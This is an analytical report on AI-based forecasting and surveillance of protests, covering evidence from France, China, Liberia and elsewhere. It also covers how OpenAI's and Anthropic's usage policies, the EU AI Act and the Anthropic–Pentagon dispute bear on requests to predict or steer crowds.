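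France first allowed the software for sports matches, concerts and festivals. A new law extends the trial to 2030, according to *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) by La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that opposes the law. Police can now also use the software around public buildings that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, for three months at a time with no limit on renewals. They could therefore use it on a march that passes such a building. The official committee that evaluated the first trial found uneven results, and the software had trouble with dense crowds and crowd movements, the two categories most relevant to a demonstration.

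After the looting, police used AI to investigate crimes that had already happened. *La police utilise Citadel, une IA surpuissante, pour traquer les pilleurs* (Bernard, 2026) describes how investigators searched thousands of hours of video with Citadel, a tool from the French company Orasio. An officer types a description, such as a black balaclava and a green rucksack, and the software finds matching clips. Orasio's founder says it does not recognise faces.

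Blanvillain (2026), in *Contre les violences urbaines, la police française expérimente une IA*, reported in the trade press on 21 October that the French police were also trying out AI to "prevent riots" by predicting crowd movements. This is weak evidence about whether riots can be forecast, because an experiment shows only what the police hope AI can do. "Crowd movements" could also mean where a crowd will walk in the next ten minutes, which is much easier to predict than whether a suburb will riot next week.

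The government did not need a forecasting model to make the largest police decision of that month. Before another day of protest on 24 October, people were posting calls to loot, and the interior minister announced the deployment of 70,000 police and gendarmes, as Public Sénat's *Mobilisation du 24 octobre* (2026) reports. The Paris police extended night-time restrictions in several districts until the following Monday, according to Journal du Net's *La Préfecture de police prolonge le couvre-feu et les restrictions à Paris* (2026). A government can learn a lot about such a movement by reading what it publishes. For the marches of 17 October, protesters had put a public map online where anyone could mark a roundabout or refinery.

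Two senators wanted to go further by expanding algorithmic cameras and letting officials ban individuals from demonstrating, according to *Maintien de l'ordre* (2026) from Au Poste, an outlet strongly critical of the police. Such a ban depends on a forecast of what a person will do at a march. In 2019 France's Constitutional Council struck down an earlier version of the ban because it gave officials too much discretion. The Hong Kong experiment showed that it is difficult to predict what individuals will do, which is another argument against such bans.

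### Does surveillance reduce protest?

The best statistical evidence that AI helps a government to control unrest concerns facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined 9,267 events in China from GDELT, covering 2014 to 2020, with a database of almost three million government contracts. It found that police and other security agencies bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after local unrest. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras, and those that bought more AI went on to hire fewer police officers.

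The places with the most unrest buy the most security AI, so a simple comparison can't show whether the purchases worked. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather and is outside police control. Weather that makes gatherings more likely was followed by less unrest in prefectures where the police had more security AI. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no such effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect richer or more modern local governments.

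Unlike the weather, the software purchases were not random. Prefectures that bought the software were often buying cameras and reorganising their police at the same time, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from the AI itself. GDELT is also error-prone, and only about a quarter of the events were protests, while the rest were demands and threats. However, the researchers found very similar levels of unrest in other sources, such as Radio Free Asia. They say they don't think China's stability comes mainly from AI.

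Even if the whole effect is real, it isn't evidence of forecasting. Facial recognition can discourage people who fear that the police will identify them later, and it can help the police find those who organised the last protest, without anyone knowing when the next one will happen.

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (*Journal of Democracy*, 2026), Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that no government can escape a trade-off when it uses prediction to label people as risky. If the cut-off for the label is low, the police harass many harmless people, who may turn against the government, but if it is high, the police miss real opponents.

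Opponents are usually rare, so most flags will be wrong, as with alarms about rare uprisings. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of a million would join a protest, and the police can choose between two cut-offs. The figures are invented:

| Cut-off | Protesters flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right | Protesters missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 800 | 9,990 | 7% | 200 |
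| High | 400 | 999 | 29% | 600 |

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people adapt by wearing masks or using coded language, and that local officials manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them. They expect governments to swing between tightening controls and suddenly loosening them, which they call "threshold whiplash". Their main example is the end of China's Covid restrictions after the blank-paper protests of 2022. The example is fairly weak, because lockdowns were not a system for predicting dissent and the government was also under economic pressure to change course.

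In June 2022, people whose savings were frozen in rural banks planned to protest in Zhengzhou. Officials turned the health codes of 1,317 depositors red, which stopped them from travelling. After a national outcry, the authorities punished five officials. Although the officials had known whom to stop, a large crowd of depositors protested in the city the next month.

The argument is weakest where people have no way to resist. In Xinjiang, according to Ryan and colleagues, early versions of a police system wrongly classified some people as high-risk, and officers were ordered to follow it without question. A government that can detain innocent people with few consequences for itself has no strong reason to raise the cut-off. A better model also eases the trade-off because it can reduce both kinds of error at once, though it can't eliminate them.

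The two papers are more compatible than they look, because Beraja and colleagues measured ordinary local unrest, which surveillance may well reduce on average, while Anastasopoulos and Lian are concerned with the occasional large failure. Under Kuran's theory, reducing local unrest through surveillance could even lead to a large failure, because people who are afraid to protest openly also stop showing the government how angry they are.

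### Where a warning helped

There are few documented cases of a warning of unrest leading to aid, mediation or safer policing, partly because a prevented riot leaves no record. In most of these cases, the warning came from people rather than a statistical model.

The most routine example is American labour law, which requires unions to give hospitals at least ten days' notice of a strike and to notify the federal mediation service. In January 2023, nurses at several New York hospitals gave notice. Some hospitals reached agreements before the deadline. Others used the time to postpone operations and move patients, including newborns in intensive care. About 7,000 nurses then went on strike for three days. The notice left the nurses free to strike, and at some hospitals it helped make a strike unnecessary.

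Kenya built a warning network after violence following its December 2007 election killed more than 1,000 people. For the 2010 constitutional referendum, the Uwiano platform collected text messages about threats and rumours and passed them to local peace committees and the police. The referendum was peaceful, and the UN Development Programme, which supported the project, credited it with averting more than 100 incidents in the Rift Valley. But that figure comes from a sponsor and there was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many of those incidents would have turned violent without the platform.

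Mediators have also worked directly with protesters. After a neighbourhood watch volunteer killed Trayvon Martin, a Black teenager, in Sanford, Florida, in 2012, the US Justice Department sent staff from its Community Relations Service to work with officials, clergy and march organisers. Very large rallies passed without serious violence. Everyone could already see the tension, so the mediators' contribution was to help the town respond to it.

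The police response may matter more than early warning. The psychologist Clifford Stott and colleagues studied England football fans at the 2004 European Championship in Portugal, where police needed no forecast beyond the fixture list. In the host cities, the police kept riot gear out of sight, talked to fans and dealt early with individuals who caused trouble, and there was almost no disorder. Two riots involving England fans broke out in Albufeira, a resort under a different police force that had not adopted these methods. A beach resort differs from a match venue in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

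Two studies in Liberia could be combined into a better test. Robert Blair, Christopher Blattman and Alexandra Hartman used surveys of 242 towns and villages to forecast local violence, including riots. Their models correctly predicted up to 88 percent of the violence in 2012, but there were so many false positives that overall accuracy was only 33 to 50 percent. In a separate experiment, the same researchers studied the effects of training in how to settle disputes, which was offered to 86 of 246 towns chosen at random. A year later, those towns had resolved more of their land disputes and had less violence than the others, but they also had more extrajudicial punishment.

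False alarms matter less for a programme like this, because a town that was never going to riot can still use the training. No published study appears to have compared the results of sending mediators to the towns with the highest forecast risk with the results of sending them to randomly chosen towns.

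## What AI models should do when asked to anticipate or steer crowds

A mediator who hopes to settle strikes and a security service that hopes to break them could both ask a chatbot where a strike is most likely next month. The model usually can't check who is asking. AI companies' rules, and in Europe some laws, partly determine how it should respond.

### The rules in force

AI companies write two kinds of rules. A usage policy lists what customers may not do, and the company can close the accounts of people who break it. A model specification describes how the model should respond, and the company trains the model to follow it.

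OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, ban political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization activities". They also ban monitoring or profiling people without authorisation, and any police, intelligence or national security use that OpenAI has not approved. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning narrowly, as messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, but does not define demobilization. The term probably refers to discouraging people from voting, since it is listed with election interference, but it could also cover discouraging them from protesting.

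In its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models not to help anyone manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups, and customers cannot turn this rule off. For example, a model may write a persuasive speech for a general audience, but should refuse to write posts that stir up anti-government feeling among young British adults by exploiting their money worries. OpenAI revised the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to this rule.

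Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more permissive about campaigning. It bans deceptive political content but not campaigning itself, an approach Anthropic adopted in an earlier update to leave room for legitimate political discourse. The policy also bans tracking people's movements, online activity or associations without their consent, and gives predictive policing as an example. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents, dates the current text to 12 November 2026.

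Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave, relies more on judgement. It has a short list of absolute bans, including one on helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, but most requests about protests would fall under its general guidance on power. Claude should consider whether those using power follow a fair process, are accountable to courts, elections or the press, and act openly. Anthropic counts surveilling or suppressing political dissidents as illegitimate, and compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

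Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort the behaviour of a person or group, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. A company that breaks either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

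Other rules concern a model's general abilities. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should assess four major risks. One is harmful manipulation, which includes distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the abilities that call for extra safeguards.

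In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk to assess before release and began handling it through its usage rules. In Fortune (2025), Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called the change a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. A British experiment with 19 models shows that researchers can measure part of it, namely how far one conversation shifts one person's views. But a fake movement needs hundreds of accounts, which a company can detect only once people are using the model.

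Models don't always follow the rules written for them. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on an earlier version of Claude's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. The averages come from different sets of rules, so they don't show which model was safer. Both models are now old.

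### Forecasts that name nobody

None of these rules specifically bans forecasting protest in an area without naming anyone. The European Commission explained in its February 2025 guidelines that predictions about places generally fall outside the AI Act's ban on crime prediction, because they don't assess an individual. Forecasting a lawful march is further outside the ban, because the march isn't a crime.

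OpenAI's rules depend more on who is asking. An aid agency can request a forecast for a city without special permission, but a police force needs OpenAI's approval even if the forecast names nobody.

Anthropic's policy is harder to apply. It mentions predictive policing, which usually includes maps of where crime is likely, in a rule about tracking people. The same section exempts "aggregated or anonymized analysis" unless someone uses it for a banned purpose. The policy also bans using Anthropic's models to suggest law enforcement decisions, but its examples, such as whom to investigate or arrest, mostly concern individuals. A police force could argue that the policy lets it forecast how many officers to send to a square, but seeking a forecast in order to stop a lawful march would probably break a separate ban on police uses that impair civil liberties.

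A forecast can also identify people without naming them. If a model predicted a protest by health workers in a town with a single clinic and 12 staff, the police would quickly have a list of suspects. EMBERS's alerts could have had this effect in a small town. A sensible rule would treat a forecast about a group that small as if it named each member.

### Five requests

The rules are easier to compare when applied to particular requests. The last column gives the answer that seems best for each request, which is sometimes more definite than the rules.

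| Request | What the user would probably do next | Best answer |
|---|---|---|
| An aid agency wants the risk of unrest by country and month | Move supplies and staff | Give the forecast |
| A city wants the likely size of a march it has permitted | Plan transport, first aid and street closures | Give a range |
| A ministry wants the names of probable organisers | Watch, question or arrest them | Refuse |
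| A union wants the message that will bring most members out | Send it openly, under its own name | Help, but keep it honest |
| A consultancy wants fake personas to calm a protest | Deceive the protesters | Refuse |

The aid agency's request breaks none of the rules, so the main danger is a bad forecast. The model should define what counts as unrest, give a probability for each month and compare it with the country's base rate. It should distinguish new unrest from unrest already under way. Anthropic wants Claude to convey no more confidence than it has, so here Claude should say that its skill at forecasting protests is largely untested.

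If the government of one of those countries sent the same request, the answer would probably add little to what its officials already knew. If an insurer used the forecast to price a shopkeeper's policy, Anthropic would also require the insurer to have a qualified person review the model's recommendation and to tell the shopkeeper that it had used AI.

The city already knows the date, route and organisers from the permit application. An estimate of the crowd's size would help it provide enough buses and avoid a crush. The model should treat online pledges with caution, since far fewer students in the Hong Kong experiment marched than had planned to. Sharing the estimate with the organisers would let them correct it and make it harder for the city to use an inflated figure as an excuse to cancel the march. If the city then asked which participants were likely to cause trouble, the model should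 decline, because that request concerns individuals.

The ministry asks for names from the start. Anthropic's policy forbids tracking people's associations without their consent, and it forbids suggesting whom the police should investigate. OpenAI bans unauthorised profiling, and its approval process does not obviously offer the ministry an exemption. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI also refuses to support using its tools to retaliate against people for lawfully exercising their rights.

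The AI Act is weaker here than the company rules. Its ban covers predictions that someone will commit a crime, so predicting that someone will organise a lawful march appears to fall outside it. European data protection law is more relevant because it gives extra protection to information that reveals political opinions.

The ministry might reply that it only wants to negotiate. In that case it can invite the union's elected leaders, whose names are public, and the model can help draft the invitation. The ministry needs a prediction only to find people who haven't come forward, and they may have good reasons for that.

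The union's request is the hardest of the five to classify. Calling a strike isn't campaigning under OpenAI's definition, since it involves no candidate, party or ballot measure. But if teachers are striking against a government, a message to them might count as lobbying, which OpenAI bans but doesn't define on the same page. If the model tailored the message to the worries of newly qualified teachers, it could also resemble the Model Spec's example of posts aimed at young British adults. Anthropic's policy would allow an honest appeal to members.

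A model can reasonably draft a message that tells all members what the dispute is about, what the union is demanding and when to turn up. It should be more careful about trying to maximise turnout, because the British experiment suggests that a model told only to do that might exaggerate. The union should check the facts and avoid inventing a turnout figure. It can still test two honest drafts on random groups of members and send everyone the more effective one.

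An employer might ask for the message that would keep most staff at work. If the model helps the union write an honest appeal, it should help the employer write one too. It should refuse to score individual workers for either side. OpenAI's rules may not treat the two sides equally, because the ban on demobilization could apply to the employer but not to the union.

The consultancy's plan works only if protesters mistake the personas for people like themselves, even though it names nobody and may want to prevent violence. Anthropic's policy bans fake personas that mislead people about how widely a view is held, and it bans selling such a service. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* also forbids using agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to automate influence operations. OpenAI bans deceit and impersonation. The AI Act might not apply, because a regulator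 would have to show that significant harm was likely, and the consultancy would argue that a calmer crowd was safer.

One detail can change the best answer to each of these requests. An AI model could help the consultancy with a public appeal for calm under the city's name, but it should refuse to help the union send its honest message from 500 invented teachers. When users want to influence a crowd, whether they do so openly matters more than which side they are on. If they only want a forecast, the more important considerations are whether the answer points to particular people and what the user will do with it.

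### Should governments have these forecasts at all?

The researchers who built EMBERS think forecasts can help citizens by making the government aware of their grievances. They also suggest that forecasting may ease transitions to democracy. The first idea fits Kuran's theory of hidden opinions, since a government that people fear may learn about public anger only when it is too late to respond peacefully.

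But protesters usually want the government to hear them, and officials can learn their demands without a model. A forecast gives the government more time, perhaps a week to negotiate before the march. That helps the protesters only if the government wants to negotiate. The claim about democracy is more speculative, since a week's warning could also help a dictator stay in power.

Grill criticizes forecasters for treating protest as a risk. A model could easily do the same. Asked about "threats to stability", it might list a peaceful march alongside an armed attack. It should give separate probabilities for a march and for violence, and describe a lawful protest as a lawful protest. Anthropic already wants Claude to prefer neutral terms on political subjects.

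Neutral wording won't change what the police do with a model's answer, and an ambulance service does have to treat a large crowd as a practical problem. The criticism is more useful as an argument about whom forecasts serve. People planning to march may also want to know whether the police are likely to close the square, how hot it will be, or where a crowd that size could get stuck. A model that estimates turnout for a city should answer their questions just as readily.

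Another proposal is to publish forecasts, so that protesters, shopkeepers and ministers all see the same numbers. VIEWS already publishes its monthly forecasts of conflict deaths. Publication lets outsiders check a forecaster's record, and lets organisers challenge the numbers in court if officials ban a march because of a forecast.

Even when a forecast is public, some people can do more with it than others. A government can close a street and an insurer can cancel a policy, while a shopkeeper can do little with a probability. Publishing a turnout forecast may also change the turnout. The case for publication is therefore strongest for broad forecasts, such as monthly scores for countries, and for the past accuracy of every system a government uses. It is weakest for daily alerts that identify a small group. Forecasters could keep those alerts sealed until the date they cover has passed,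 then release them for scoring without the details of small groups.

A public chatbot's forecasts are already closer to being published than those of EMBERS were, because a protest organiser can ask the chatbot the same question as a minister. This no longer holds if the minister has a special version.

### Open models and unknown purposes

A common objection to refusals is that they only send people to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a company watching. This has probably happened, since the protest-monitoring tool in OpenAI's *Peer Review* case seems to have used such a model.

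Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user connected with Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, which evidently did not depend on ChatGPT for planning. But OpenAI learned about these operations because the user came to ChatGPT, and it would lose this source of information if refusals drove such users to open models.

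A second objection is that a model can't verify a user's purpose. Anthropic's answer is to have Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. The idea can be written as a rule. If *m* is the share of senders who would misuse the answer, helping does more good than harm when

(1 − *m*) × benefit to an honest user > *m* × extra harm from a dishonest one

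Suppose 1,000 people ask an AI model for a list of probable protest organisers. Of these, 990 are researchers or journalists, and ten work for security services and would misuse the list. If the list is worth 1 point to each honest user and each misuse does 200 points of harm, answering produces 990 points of benefit and 2,000 of harm, so the model should refuse even though 99 percent of the people asking are honest. It could answer if fewer than about one in 200 were dishonest. If people ask for a country's monthly risk score instead, answering adds almost no harm, so the model can answer even if many of them are officials with bad intentions.

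The rule also makes the first objection more precise. "Extra" harm means harm beyond what the user could have done anyway. If an open model would provide nine-tenths of the same help, the extra harm falls from 200 points to 20, and the total from 2,000 to 200. By this arithmetic, the model that received the request should now hand over the list.

That conclusion is hard to accept for two reasons. First, if every developer reasons this way, each can use the others as an excuse, and the list becomes easy to get everywhere. Second, Anthropic argues that seizing power has always needed "many hands", such as soldiers and clerks, and that enough refusals can stop it even though each person could be replaced. Both arguments are weaker when the request comes from a large state that can run its own models than when it comes from a local police force or a small consultancy without engineers, for which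 a refusal may be a real obstacle.

Asking users to explain themselves won't solve the problem, because they can lie. OpenAI tells its models never to ask about intent just to decide whether to refuse. Its Model Spec also gives the example of a 41-year-old father who asks a model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments and relevant information but not tailor the persuasion to him, because a user could pretend to be the person they want to manipulate.

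### Good causes and neutrality

Someone who calms an angry crowd is still steering it. A rule that allowed deception for good ends would require the model to judge which crowds should be smaller, and a government will nearly always describe its aim as public safety. The consultancy also can't be sure of the effect, because personas that make a march look small might bring more people out, as low expectations of turnout did in Hong Kong.

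This isn't a reason to refuse every kind of steering. The mediators in Sanford, Florida, were trying to influence a crowd, but the organisers knew who they were and could tell them to leave. Anthropic suggests that Claude should be suspicious of its own influence on someone if it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to find out. This test is useful here because the mediators pass it and the consultancy doesn't.

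It is hard for a model to be neutral between a government and the people protesting against it, because treating both sides the same may still favour the state. If the model gives both the same help, the government can combine it with police, cameras and phone records, which the protesters don't have. If the model refuses to help either, the government still has its own analysts.

AI companies could restrict conduct that mainly states can carry out, such as mass surveillance and preventive arrest, and leave ordinary political work alone. Anthropic's policy is fairly close to this. OpenAI's policy restricts police and intelligence agencies, but its bans on lobbying and campaigning at scale also affect small groups that could use AI to make up for a lack of staff.

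Both companies also make exceptions. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions for certain government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI can approve otherwise prohibited uses for particular partners, and its main example is national security and police work. Some states may therefore work under looser rules than the published ones, and a protest group is unlikely to negotiate a similar contract.

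### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows what can happen when a developer tries to keep a limit in such a contract. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic's apparent refusal to allow surveillance uses was already annoying the Trump administration in 2025, and law enforcement agencies felt constrained by its policy.

The larger dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation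 Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government has a serious argument that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and that an army can't depend on a supplier that might change a tool in the middle of an operation. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) raise a related concern about Anthropic from outside government. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, they argue that calling a company document a constitution risks obscuring who has the power to shape an AI's behaviour and who is accountable for it.

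Anthropic argues that the law hasn't caught up with what AI can do. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the American government can buy records of people's movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a capable model could combine them into a picture of almost anyone's life. The same method would be a good way to produce the ministry's list of probable organisers, and on Amodei's reading much of it could be legal. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes would then give protesters little protection.

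OpenAI tries to accept both arguments in its principles. It leaves decisions about government use to accountable democratic institutions, but it also refuses to support mass domestic surveillance. If a democratic government insisted on such surveillance, OpenAI would have to choose between deferring to that government and refusing its request.

The surveillance limit that Anthropic sought applied to Americans, and OpenAI's definition of domestic surveillance covers people within a government's own jurisdiction. Most American forecasting programmes, from Camelot to EMBERS, studied other countries. If an American intelligence agency wanted a list of likely protest organisers in Caracas, neither limit would clearly apply. The companies' general rules against tracking people would apply, unless a government contract had changed them.
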